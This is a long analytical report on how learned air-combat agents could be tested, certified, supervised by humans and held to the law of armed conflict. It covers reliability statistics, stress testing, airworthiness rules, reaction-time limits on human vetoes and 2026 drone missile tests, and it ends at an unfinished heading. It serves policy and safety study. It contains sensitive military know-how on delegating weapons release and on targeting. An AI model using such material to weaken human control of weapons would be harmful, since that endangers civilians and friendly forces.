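Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot show that software meets the very low failure rates life-critical systems need. Their target is one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or about one in ten billion hours, which is more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait about 114 years for the first failure.

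Their model treats each input to the software as a separate chance to fail. If K is the number of inputs per hour and p the chance of failure on each, then:

P(failure within t hours) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

PHANG-MAN sends 50 commands a second, or 180,000 an hour. At that rate, an agent must make fewer than one disastrous error per 18 billion commands to fail less than once in 100,000 hours.

Engineers can also repair each fault they find and project the improvement forward, but reaching the target this way can take far too long. Butler and Finelli made such a projection using data from an experiment in which programmers removed faults one by one. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years,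 because rare faults seldom cause failures. This kind of projection is even less suitable for a learned agent, because retraining a network can change its response to any situation, whereas repairing a conventional program can leave most of it unchanged.

They also question the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Engineers rely on this assumption when they have several programs vote on each command. Two agents trained in the same simulator would have a similar problem. If the simulator exaggerates how fast an F-16 turns, both may vote for a turn that the aircraft cannot make.

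The objection is strongest for failure rates below one in ten million hours. Butler and Finelli class one in 100,000 hours as moderate reliability, where testing is expensive but not unreasonable. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". These positions are compatible, and they suggest requiring only modest reliability figures from a learned agent and getting the remaining assurance from other sources.

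Run time assurance is the usual place to look, because the accident rate is then at most the rate of dangerous commands multiplied by the chance that the override fails to correct one. Suppose the override has the record of Auto GCAS, 1,670 clean activations, so its failure probability is below 0.18%. The target of one accident in 100,000 hours then allows the agent one dangerous command every 180 hours. About 540 hours without a dangerous command would show this, instead of 300,000 hours without an accident. (Each bound has 95% confidence, so the combination has at least 90%.)

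The saving in testing disappears if the agent relies on the override. If the agent triggers it once an hour, the override must fail less than once in 100,000 activations, and proving that by testing alone takes 300,000 activations without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the override works as well in the situations the agent creates as it did in its own tests. Because the override is simple, engineers can analyse it to strengthen the case. But this argument covers only limits that an override can enforce. It doesn't cover collisions that an opponent can force, or how well the agent fights.

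### What simulation can add

Simulation can supply the missing hours. Saab's computers could in principle run a billion hours, and if no failures occurred, the failure rate would be below about three per billion hours. But that rate applies to the simulated aircraft, so the engineers would still have to show that the simulator is accurate.

The team can test the simulator by using it to predict, before each flight, a range for quantities such as the closest approach and the height lost, then counting the results that fall outside those ranges. If all 21 flights matched the predictions, up to 13% of future flights might still not match, by the same calculation used for other clean records. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems, requires formal validation of such simulations and a record of the hardware and software they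 run on.

Ordinary simulation spends most of its time on uneventful fights. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers developed for an airliner collision-avoidance system, looks for failures directly. A second learning program controls disturbances such as gusts, delays and sensor errors, and tries to make the agent fail in the most likely way:

maximise: B × [failure] + Σ log P(xₜ)

xₜ is the disturbance at step t, and P(xₜ) is its probability in real flight. The bracket is 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise, and B is a large bonus. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so the program loses reward for using unlikely disturbances. It might find that a routine position error and a slightly late message at the merge are enough to cause a collision.

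For a dogfight, the formula needs to change so that it still penalizes the program for unlikely gusts but not for unlikely turns by the opponent. A gust is no more likely because it would hurt the agent, but an enemy will fly an unusual turn because it works. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends similar automated searches for outliers, as well as adversarial testing.

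A search of this kind finds failures but does not say how often they will happen. To estimate that, engineers can use importance sampling, in which they simulate dangerous conditions too often and then correct for it:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ fᵢ × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

In this formula, fᵢ is 1 if simulated fight i ends in failure and 0 otherwise, P is the real probability of that fight's conditions, and Q is the probability used in the simulation.

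Suppose a strong gust at the merge occurs in one real fight in 1,000, and engineers include it in half of 10,000 simulated fights. Each gusty fight then gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If 50 of them end in a collision, the estimated rate of such collisions is 50 × 0.002/10,000, or one in 100,000 fights. Without oversampling gusts, the engineers would need 100,000 simulated fights to see one such collision on average.

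This estimate covers only the anticipated danger, the gust. If the 5,000 fights without the gust had no failures, the failure rate in such fights could still be as high as 0.06%, 60 times the estimate. A reviewer who sees a very small probability should ask which dangers it includes.

### Permission to test and approval for service

Under Department of the Air Force policy, every aircraft needs an airworthiness assessment and an approval before its first flight. The criteria are in the Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (MIL-HDBK-516). The handbook is guidance, so the airworthiness authority can adapt it. For each aircraft, the authority agrees a certification basis, the set of criteria that apply. The programme then shows that the design meets each one, for example by analysis or a flight test.

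In the UK, Defence Standard 00-970 sets design requirements for military aircraft, and the military aviation regulations govern their approval. The UK government's *RA 5000 Series* (2026) has separate rules for changes to an approved design and for permits to fly during development. The UK updated both in May 2026.

Software certification developed around a chain of evidence in which an engineer writes a requirement, traces it to a piece of code and tests that code. Inspectors can follow the chain in both directions and find code that serves no requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that machine learning instead infers a function from data. In a trained network, no line of code or single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "keep 500 feet from the opponent".

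The usual measures of test coverage are also uninformative for neural networks. The code of a simple network is a short list of multiplications and additions repeated for every neuron, so a single test could achieve full coverage and reveal almost nothing about the agent's behaviour.

The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) acknowledges that learned functions typically do not meet all of the handbook's expectations for verifying software, and that programmes may need special architectures and their own version of the criteria. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) call neural network control "difficult or impossible to certify" under the handbook's 2014 edition, MIL-HDBK-516C, and examine how run time assurance could satisfy its criteria. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel found similar conflicts between machine learning and design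 standards outside fighters, in a study of software that recognises airport runway signs.

In April 2024, James Valpiani of the Test Pilot School said that there was no pathway to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning, as Breaking Defense reported. The X-62A had already been flying learned agents for more than a year under permission to test, which is a different approval from certification of an aircraft's design.

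Under the US Air Force's *Airworthiness Approvals* (2022), a Military Type Certificate is for a design that substantially meets its certification basis, while a Military Flight Release is for one that does not and comes with restrictions and an expiry condition. Every test of an aircraft in development needs a flight release, even if the basic aircraft already has a type certificate.

On the military risk scale, a hazard that could kill someone rates as Serious or High unless its probability is "Improbable", generally less than one in a million. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million failure-free trials. A Serious or High risk normally counts against a type certificate, but the authority can use its discretion, and it can also issue a flight release for operational use. A learned agent could therefore enter service without a type certificate, provided a named official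 accepted the risk.

The Air Force Test Center (2020) at Edwards has its own procedure for temporary changes to test aircraft. Engineers first assess the hazards and decide whether the change affects airworthiness. A memo of September 2025, valid for at most a year, let the centre's chief engineers issue releases for changes that complied fully with the handbook. Other changes went to the director of engineering. An agent doing safety-critical work probably wouldn't comply fully, so this shortcut would help most with a design whose safeguards keep the agent out of that role.

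### New guidance in 2025 and 2026

A new edition of the handbook, MIL-HDBK-516D, appeared on 29 May 2026, according to the consultancy Dayton Aerospace's post *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria*. It separates the checks needed before flight testing from those needed before operations, so a test team can see which checks may wait. In a 2025 preview, *Preparing for MIL-HDBK-516D*, the consultancy said that existing contracts would stay on the old edition, and that the new one would drop most criteria about how developers work and concentrate on measurable results.

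That could help developers of learned agents, who cannot follow the traditional process, but they would still have to produce the results. Neither post mentions criteria for machine learning. The 2022 advisory on learned functions was still among the current documents in Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library* in early 2026.

Pentagon guidance on testing has grown faster than the rules for approval. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February, and the guidebook on autonomous systems followed in September. The later guidebook recommends safety arguments, run time assurance and certification task by task, but nobody is required to follow it. The Pentagon's main rules for operational testing of AI are in the binding December 2024 manual, which requires an independent set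 of test data that developers never see. As issued, however, the manual excludes reinforcement learning, the method behind most dogfighting agents, until procedures for testing it mature.

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a November 2024 directive on dependable AI, sets general duties for AI projects across defence. A learned agent would have to satisfy it as well as the aviation regulations.

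Civil regulators are also writing rules, which military authorities may borrow. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published a proposal for detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) describes a framework for AI that assists people or works with them and is built with methods including supervised and unsupervised learning. An agent that flies a whole dogfight goes well beyond assistance, and EASA has no authority over fighters.

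The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE's project list gave a target of 31 December 2026. The standard would give developers and inspectors an agreed process for the learned part, but they would still need evidence that a particular agent is safe at the merge.

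### Which evidence survives new weights

Retraining replaces the weights, the numbers that determine how the network behaves. The Department of Defense notes that the same training inputs can yield different models, so even an exact repeat of the training may not reproduce the old agent. Version 8 therefore starts with no clean trials of its own, and Version 7's record is relevant only if engineers can show that the two behave alike.

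As one check, the engineers can feed both versions the same recorded situations and compare their commands. Twenty hours of flight at 50 commands a second provide 3.6 million comparisons. The engineers can then study the largest differences, especially those near a limit. But small differences in command can lead to quite different fights, so the team must also test version 8 in complete simulated fights.

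After retraining, evidence that never depended on the agent's weights remains valid. Tests of the override still count if its software and assumptions have not changed, because its guarantee holds whatever the agent commands. Measurements of the airframe and sensors also still count. Win rates and results against trained adversaries no longer do, since the new version may have lost an old weakness and gained another.

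The table applies this to the sample programme. "Release" means the Military Flight Release for testing.

| Change | Evidence that still applies | Evidence to repeat | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to version 6 | Version 6's own results, if the aircraft is unchanged | Check of the installed software | None, if the release still covers version 6 |
| New weights from the same training plan | Airframe, sensors, override, simulator | Comparison with version 7, simulated fights, new adversaries, first flights | None, if the release covers any agent behind these safeguards |
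| New reward or training opponents | The same | All of the above, plus the analysis of unsafe commands | The same, if the analysis finds no new hazard |
| New processor | Airframe, sensors | Timing, replay of recorded inputs, a sample of fights, and the override if it shares the processor | New assessment |
| New sensor for tracking the opponent | Airframe, and the override if it uses other data | Errors and delays, simulator predictions, all tests of the agent | New assessment |
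| Lower minimum height | Fights that never came near the old minimum | Override tests and fights near the new minimum | New release |
| No safety pilot | Airframe, sensors, tests of the override alone | Every argument that relied on the pilot | New release |

The second row will be used most often, and it depends on how the programme words its release. Under the US Air Force rules, any change to the documented configuration, restrictions or intended use needs a new approval, so if the release covers only version 7, each retraining needs a new release. But one approval can cover several configurations if the assessment included them. A programme could therefore ask the authority to assess the safeguards against any command an agent might send, and describe the agent as a replaceable part with a fixed interface.

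Suppose engineers finish version 8 on a Friday. Over the weekend it flies 30,000 simulated fights without a failure, which puts its failure rate in simulation below 0.01% per fight. On Monday it makes three real flights without a failure, but those flights alone are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. They still help check the simulator's predictions for version 8, but the statistical case depends on the simulator and the override.

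### Fast updates and slow approval

ACE's crews could change agents between practice fights, as Valpiani told Defense One, but preparing for those flights took much longer. Search describes months of detailed planning with dozens of organisations, and a build-up in which each team moved from software simulation to tests with real hardware before it flew. One team had an agent flying within six months, which was quick for a programme where training could take years. Search raises the concern that such timetables force teams to give up exploring better algorithms.

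*Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), a Department of War memo to its senior leaders, endorses modular designs and "continuous test and evaluation". Continuous testing suits a learned agent because automated tests can run on every new version. But a programme can also use it as an excuse to count the short records of many versions as one long record. It should report the clean trials for each version separately and state which evidence it has carried over from earlier versions.

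Slow approval is also a safety risk, because a trick that beats version 7 keeps working against the whole fleet until an update arrives. Version 8 may fix the weakness, but it will have been through few trials and may have a new, worse one. The Department of Defense's manual requires testers to support ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode if a fielded system performs badly. Returning to an earlier version helps only if that version is still available and matches the aircraft's current sensors and processor. The programme should also agree in peacetime on the shortest set of tests for an urgent update, and on who may accept the risk of skipping the others.

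## Supervising a fight measured in seconds

The safety case for a dogfighting agent usually relies partly on a person who can step in. In the X-62A's dogfights of September 2023, this was the safety pilot, who had a cut-off switch. If the reported 1,200 miles per hour (1,760 feet a second) was the closing speed, the two aircraft were at one point about 1.1 seconds from a collision. An agent that sends 50 commands a second, as PHANG-MAN did, sends about 55 in that time. A human supervisor has time for about one action, and only if they have already decided what to do.

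### What fits into a second

People who are waiting for a light to come on take roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when it does. Frank Kendall gives a similar figure, a few tenths of a second, for the best pilots. A supervisor takes longer because there may be no clear signal to react to. The supervisor has to see that a turn is going wrong, judge whether the agent will correct it, and then take over. The aircraft then needs time to respond.

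The table covers a head-on approach at 1,200 miles per hour. The first three times are assumptions, which a programme should replace with measurements of its own pilots. The last is the time an aircraft needs to move 500 feet sideways in a 4 g turn, if the opponent keeps flying straight.

| Step | Time | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | 0.5 seconds | 880 feet |
| Decide to take over | 1.0 second | 1,760 feet |
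| Press the switch and start to turn | 0.3 seconds | 530 feet |
| Move 500 feet to one side | 2.8 seconds | 4,930 feet |
| Total | 4.6 seconds | 8,100 feet |

The supervisor would have to start reacting when the aircraft were a mile and a half apart. If the agent makes its dangerous turn later than that, the supervisor cannot notice it in time. Faster reactions would not solve the problem, because the last step alone takes 4,930 feet. A safety case should therefore not count the safety pilot as protection against a late turn at the merge.

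The pilot can do more about dangers that build up slowly. At 450 knots, an aircraft one nautical mile from the edge of the test range takes eight seconds to reach it. The pilot can also end the session after two passes that were closer than planned.

Requiring a person to approve each gun shot raises a different problem, because the approval may come too late. When two aircraft pass head-on at 450 knots each, the opponent is within gun range for 1.6 seconds under the scoring rule of the 2020 trials. If the agent aims perfectly but must wait for approval, a delay of a quarter of a second loses only 2% of the damage it could do in the pass, because long-range hits score little damage. A one-second delay loses 37%, and a delay of 1.8 seconds loses all of it.

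A person could therefore approve head-on shots in time by pressing a button whenever the software showed a cue. But a quarter of a second is only long enough to respond to the cue, not to check whether it is right, so the approval would add almost nothing.

### Where a person can decide

A human is in the loop when an action cannot happen until they approve it. A human on the loop watches and can stop the action. A programme can combine both kinds of supervision.

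| Decision | What the person must know | If the data link fails | At close range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the mission and area | Who else could be there, and how the agent recognises an enemy | The approval stands until it expires | Works, but covers aircraft that nobody has checked |
| Approve a target before the merge | Which aircraft it is, and why it counts as hostile | The agent continues or breaks off, under a rule set before take-off | Works while the agent keeps track of that aircraft |
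| Approve each shot | Which aircraft is in the sight, and who is near it | The agent cannot fire | Works from a settled position behind the target, but rarely head-on |
| Veto a shot | The same, plus a warning that the shot is coming | The agent fires, unless it needs a live link to do so | Usually leaves too little time between warning and shot |
| Abort the fight | Whether the fight has gone wrong | The agent needs its own rule for breaking off | Works over several seconds, but turning away can give the enemy a shot |

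Approving the target before the merge gives a person the most time for the most important judgement. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 miles per hour cover 20 miles in a minute, so an operator who first sees the target at that distance has up to a minute to identify it. A chance to shoot during the turning fight may last a second, but the target's identity doesn't change, so the operator could approve the target beforehand and leave only the timing of the shot to software.

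This approval is only as reliable as the agent's tracking. In a two-against-two fight, the agent might lose track of the approved aircraft behind its own tail, then detect a friendly one a few seconds later and mistake it for the first. Approval should therefore lapse whenever the track breaks, even though the agent will then give up some legitimate shots.

Rules for a failed link also involve a trade-off. If the aircraft breaks off whenever it loses contact, an enemy can end the fight by jamming the link, but if it fights on, nobody can call it back after discovering that the target is friendly. With a veto, the agent may also treat silence as consent, when the supervisor could be silent because they agree, are busy or have lost the link.

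### Aboard, nearby or on the ground

A safety pilot on board feels each manoeuvre as it happens and needs no data link, but may black out in a hard turn. The X-62A's weapons were simulated, so its safety pilots' record is not evidence about the use of force.

A pilot in another aircraft can give an agent tasks without flying its aircraft. TWZ reports a test by Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works and a University of Iowa laboratory in which a "battle manager" aboard an L-39 jet assigned targets on a touchscreen. Two AI-controlled L-29 jets then worked together against two mock enemies, using simulated weapons.

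In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave high-level instructions to an uncrewed YFQ-44A, the test version of Anduril's FQ-44A, as Stassis (2026) describes in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. Software aboard the aircraft interpreted and carried out the instructions, according to 曾 (2026) in *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*.

Both tests are consistent with having a person choose the task while software handles the manoeuvres, but they are weaker evidence that the same person could supervise a dogfight. A fighter pilot also has to fly an aircraft and perhaps watch an enemy. If the pilot looks away from the touchscreen for two seconds, two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 1,200 miles per hour get 3,520 feet closer.

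An operator on the ground doesn't have to fly an aircraft and can ask colleagues for advice. But the picture on the screen is always slightly out of date, and each command takes time to arrive. If these delays total one second, the operator in the earlier example must start reacting at about 9,900 feet instead of 8,100. Ground operators are therefore better placed to identify a target at long range than to rescue an aircraft at the merge.

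### Trust, too much and too little

*An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022) describes AI flying the aircraft while the pilot concentrates on tasks better suited to a human. This works only if the pilot's trust matches the agent's ability. A pilot who trusts the agent too little neglects those tasks to keep watching it, or to take over when it is flying well, while one who trusts it too much may not be watching when it makes a mistake.

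Automation bias is a form of excessive trust in which people accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, or assume that all is well because it has raised no alarm. Someone given a quarter of a second to approve a shot practically has to accept the suggestion unchecked.

Alongside its work on agents, DARPA's ACE programme studied whether pilots would trust the AI or take the controls back from it, according to Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*. SoarTech led the first phase of the trust research with the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory, Collins Aerospace and Raytheon. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust* describes how they modelled a pilot's trust from physiological data and how the pilot used the system. The next step was to compare that trust with the agent's real ability.

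The Iowa laboratory used a two-seat L-29 jet trainer with sensors in the cockpit. A safety pilot carried out the software's control commands while the sensors recorded the test pilot's physical responses. DARPA also looked at where the pilot's head pointed and at the distance travelled between human takeovers, a measure taken from self-driving cars.

This arrangement let the researchers study trust in a real jet before an agent was ready to fly one. It may also have made the pilots more relaxed than they would be with software at the controls, since a colleague could refuse a dangerous command. A calm pulse is also ambiguous, because pilots may be relaxed after they have checked the agent carefully or after they have stopped checking it.

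In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention. During air combat manoeuvres, participants did tasks other than flying that were related to the combat scenario, both with the system and without it. With the system, they performed the tasks better, trusted the AI more and had a lower mental workload.

The better performance and lower workload are useful results. The rise in trust is harder to judge, because it is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the AI too little before. For a safety case, the most relevant figure would be how many of the agent's dangerous manoeuvres the pilots caught with and without the system.

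Rare faults make good supervision difficult even for an alert pilot. Suppose one merge in 100 is dangerous, and a pilot stops 80% of the dangerous merges and 5% of the safe ones. Over 1,000 merges, the pilot stops 8 dangerous ones and about 50 safe ones, so about six in seven takeovers are unnecessary. A pilot who learns this from the recordings may intervene less and miss more dangerous merges.

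A long distance between takeovers can mean either that the agent is good or that the pilot is inattentive. To tell which, testers need to plant faults and count how many the pilot catches. A study reported by PsyPost did this with 13 experienced fighter pilots, who each monitored four simulated uncrewed aircraft in six scenarios. In four of the scenarios, one of the aircraft was unreliable.

Each pilot therefore observed 24 aircraft, of which four were faulty. Researchers can see from this whether pilots pick out the faulty aircraft, and whether one fault makes them distrust the other three. But one aircraft in six is a very high fault rate, and pilots who expect faults that often will probably watch more closely than they would after months without one. A programme should also run long sessions in which a single fault appears late and without warning, while the pilot is busy with something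 else.

Being busy alone can cause a serious lapse, as it did when the F-22 pilot dived towards the Pacific while looking for another aircraft. A supervisor managing radio calls, a sensor display and a second uncrewed jet has at least as many distractions.

### The missile firings of 2026

In 2026, two American uncrewed combat aircraft fired air-to-air missiles for the first time, though neither was in a dogfight. Both fired the AIM-120, a medium-range missile, at a "digital target" that existed only as data.

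In July, the Air Force announced the first live shot from a CCA wingman drone, a YFQ-44A flying over the Mojave Desert. *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (Breaking Defense, 2026) gives the sequence according to Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president. He said Anduril's Lattice software took in data on the target's position and movement. An operator then authorised the attack by ordering the aircraft to engage, and it fired "as instructed".

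The U.S. Air Force's announcement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, says that the decision to release a weapon remains "exclusively with a human operator". It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees major weapons programmes, as saying the tests showed that such aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

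The statements are compatible if a person decides to attack and software then performs the steps up to launch. But White's wording could cover different arrangements. The parameters might allow an attack on one aircraft within the next ten seconds, or on any aircraft in a large area within the next hour. An official could describe either as a human decision, but the person deciding would know far more about the target in the first case.

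Neither the announcement nor Shushnar's statement specifies the parameters, the time between the order and the launch, or whether the operator could still cancel. The Air Force's chief of staff, General Ken Wilsbach, declined to give Breaking Defense more detail, citing operational security. Some of these details, particularly the exact timing, might help an enemy, but whether the operator could cancel is a more basic fact that anyone assessing human control would need to know.

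General Atomics' YFQ-42A followed in November over the China Lake range in California, becoming the first of these aircraft to fire from an internal weapons bay (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, quotes an Air Force statement that earlier flights with inert weapons had checked that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely.

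These tests are good evidence that a person's order can reach the aircraft and produce a launch, but little evidence that the person would notice a mistaken target, because a digital target cannot turn out to be a friendly aircraft.

Other countries had already used real targets. Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, describes a Turkish Kizilelma that fired at a target drone in December 2025 and an Australian MQ-28 that hit one later that month. Hitting a real aircraft is a harder test of the missile and the sensors, but it doesn't test identification much because the team knows beforehand which aircraft is the target. A better test of identification would put several similar aircraft on the range and feed the operator a false track.

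### Whether close combat forces delegation

Supporters of delegation argue that close combat leaves no time for human approval. An agent that waits for a person will lose head-on passes against one that fires at once. An enemy may let its own software fire without approval and also jam the link. On this view, a side that insists on approving every shot will lose aircraft without making the fight more humane.

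The timing calculations support the first step of this argument, but they do not show that software has to choose the target. DARPA's scheme for ACE leaves the choice of targets and weapon to a person, and a minute's warning at 20 miles is often enough time to make that choice. The commander then delegates the moment of firing, which is a much smaller decision. The calculations do not settle whether approval at that stage is lawful.

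A commander cannot approve a target early if it appears without warning. An unidentified aircraft might appear at two miles, about six seconds before the merge at a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour. The agent's aircraft may then be lost if the commander has forbidden it to fire at unapproved targets, but if everything in the area has been approved, the agent may shoot down a friendly aircraft or an airliner.

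Commanders can also avoid many close fights by having uncrewed jets fire missiles from a distance and ordering them to turn back before a merge. This gives up some opportunities, and it will not always work, because a faster enemy can catch an aircraft that is trying to leave. But losing an uncrewed jet need not kill anyone. An Air Force official told reporters in June 2026 that the new jets had met their goal of costing a third as much as an F-35A, according to Breaking Defense. That comes to about $28 million each. A commander might reasonably accept that loss to avoid delegating the choice of target, but would find it much harder to accept with a pilot aboard.

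A programme that chooses early approval can state it as a testable claim. For example, the agent may fire only at an aircraft that a named person approved in the last two minutes and that the agent has tracked continuously since. Testers could then run simulated fights in which a friendly aircraft crosses behind the agent just as it loses sight of its target. If 1,000 such fights produce no shot at the wrong aircraft, the rate of wrong shots in fights like these is below about 0.3%.

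## Applying the law of armed conflict

A shot can be unlawful even when an agent fires at the right aircraft, so counting shots at the wrong aircraft is not a complete test of legal compliance. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, sets three main rules for attacks. Distinction limits attacks to military targets. Proportionality limits the harm these attacks may do to civilians. Precautions are the checks that attackers must make before and during an attack. These rules bind people and states, so a lawyer would ask whether the commander who sends an agent can comply with them through its actions.

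The main treaty is *Additional Protocol I* (1977) to the Geneva Conventions. Its rules on attacks cover air warfare that may affect civilians on land. Other combat between aircraft falls mainly under customary law, the practices that states follow because they accept them as binding. A 2009 expert manual on air and missile warfare from the Harvard research programme HPCR (2014) restates these rules, but it is not a treaty and creates no new law (ISMLLW, 2025). According to its commentary, uncrewed combat aircraft that qualify as military aircraft may attack even when they act autonomously.

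### Identifying the target

Article 48 of the Protocol requires the parties to a conflict to direct their operations "only against military objectives". Under the manual, every enemy military aircraft is a military objective, with exceptions such as protected medical aircraft. A dogfighting agent therefore has to establish what an aircraft is and which side it belongs to, but doesn't have to judge what the people aboard are doing.

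The HPCR Manual lists evidence that can help identify an aircraft, including visual identification, radio replies, radar and infrared signatures, identification codes, flight behaviour and air traffic control information. At dogfighting range, a camera may show the aircraft's type, and a turn rate of 20 degrees per second rules out an airliner. The type may not show which side the aircraft is on, because both sides may fly it. A correct coded reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply may only mean that its radio has failed.

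Training usually leaves out the law of armed conflict. PHANG-MAN's inputs, for example, described the other aircraft's motion but did not identify it. Adding a penalty for shooting at civilian aircraft would not help an agent whose inputs do not show which aircraft are civilian. A programme would need separate identification software, with its own tests, to control whether the agent may fire.

Airliners need particular care. IIHL's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (2022) defines them partly by their markings and their use of air traffic routes. Sensors could pick up an airliner's transponder code, size and steady course, and the software could compare them with filed flight plans. Speed is a poor way to tell airliners from fighters, because an airliner cruises at about 450 knots, as fast as a fighter entering a merge.

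If there is doubt, the HPCR manual presumes that an airliner is not contributing to military action. An airliner keeps its protection even if it strays into a no-fly zone, so a commander cannot make an agent's attacks lawful by closing an area and telling the agent to attack everything inside. An airliner may also be in the line of fire behind the real target, so training should include passing aircraft and penalise shots that could hit them.

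Shooting down a friendly fighter by mistake doesn't in itself break the rule of distinction, which protects civilians. Coded replies and shared position data could prevent the mistake, but an agent that has only fought duels has never had to use them.

### Wreckage and the people below

Under Article 51, an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". In air combat, much of that harm could come from wreckage.

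Without air resistance, wreckage from a fighter at 15,000 feet and 450 knots would take about 30 seconds to fall and land more than four miles ahead. Air resistance shortens the distance for most debris, but a damaged aircraft that is still gliding can go much further. If heavy pieces come down across one hectare, that area contains an average of half a person on farmland with 50 people per square kilometre, or 50 people in a city with 5,000 per square kilometre.

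Software can make this kind of estimate. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, describes how Israel's Iron Dome air defence system accounts for falling debris when it times the interception of a rocket. The estimate is harder for a fighter, because nobody knows where it will be when the shot hits.

No sensor can measure the military advantage, the other half of the comparison. A commander could make that judgement in advance by marking towns on the agent's map as areas where it may not fire. Ideally, the commander would do this before choosing where to fight, because a turning fight stays over roughly the same place. The simulators discussed earlier had no people on the ground, so their agents had no incentive to avoid a kill over a town.

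### Precautions and the duty to stop

Under Article 57, attackers must do what is feasible to check the target and keep harm to civilians low, and must "cancel or suspend" an attack if the facts change. What is feasible depends on the information and time available. In the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), the lawyer Davit Khachatryan argues that uncrewed wingmen raise the standard because they give pilots more information and more time to use it. An operator who has a minute to identify a target 20 miles away would find it hard to justify attacking on a guess.

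An agent could in principle stop an attack sooner than a person could, but only if its inputs show that circumstances have changed. Neither a person nor an agent can recall shells already fired.

A pilot ejecting is one such change. Article 42 forbids attacks on anyone "parachuting from an aircraft in distress" during the descent, except airborne troops. A camera might show the canopy and seat leaving the aircraft, then the parachute, but a radar that filters out slow objects might miss the parachute. In the 2020 trials, the fight ended when an aircraft's health reached zero, so the agents never encountered what happens afterwards. An agent that kept firing at the falling aircraft could hit the pilot without aiming at them, for little military gain. It should stop firing as soon as it detects an ejection.

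A damaged aircraft leaving the fight is usually still a lawful target, because retreat is not surrender. To surrender, the crew must clearly communicate their intention, stop all hostile acts and not try to escape. The HPCR manual suggests communicating it over a common radio channel, such as a distress frequency. Sensors could detect smoke or a loss of speed, but neither is a surrender. PHANG-MAN had no radio input, so an enemy could not have surrendered to it, and its reward function would have let it score easily against a crippled opponent.

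A programme could have an operator monitor the radio and order the agent to stop. If the agent responded directly to a signal, an enemy might escape by faking surrender, though this is unlawful. The manual lets a side prescribe a reasonable way for aircraft to surrender, so designers could choose one that is hard to exploit, such as lowering the landing gear and flying a set course.

The Protocol also protects people whom wounds or sickness have left unconscious or unable to defend themselves, if an attacker recognises or should recognise this. It may be impossible to tell from another aircraft that a pilot has slumped in the cockpit, especially when an automatic system is keeping the pilot's aircraft level. Neither a human attacker nor an agent can be expected to act on a pilot's incapacity if no sensor shows it.

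The fight may also move into a neutral country's airspace, where the manual prohibits attacks. Run time assurance could keep the agent's aircraft out, but a weapon it fires can still cross the border, so the firing rule also has to check the target's position.

### Interceptions in peacetime

Fighters often meet unidentified aircraft outside armed conflict, when the law of armed conflict does not apply. Nobody may then treat an aircraft as a target simply because it belongs to another country's military. Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, the main civil aviation treaty, requires states not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

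During an interception, sensors could show whether the intercepted aircraft replies by radio, follows instructions or changes course. If it does not, they may not show why. Its radio could be broken or its crew unconscious. An agent trained to dogfight has learned to point its nose at the other aircraft, which could look like a threat during an interception. Its training did not reward flying alongside, signalling or letting the aircraft go. Such an agent should fly interceptions only after separate training and testing, with its weapons disabled unless a person authorises their use under the law that applies in peacetime.

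### Legal review of a weapon that keeps changing

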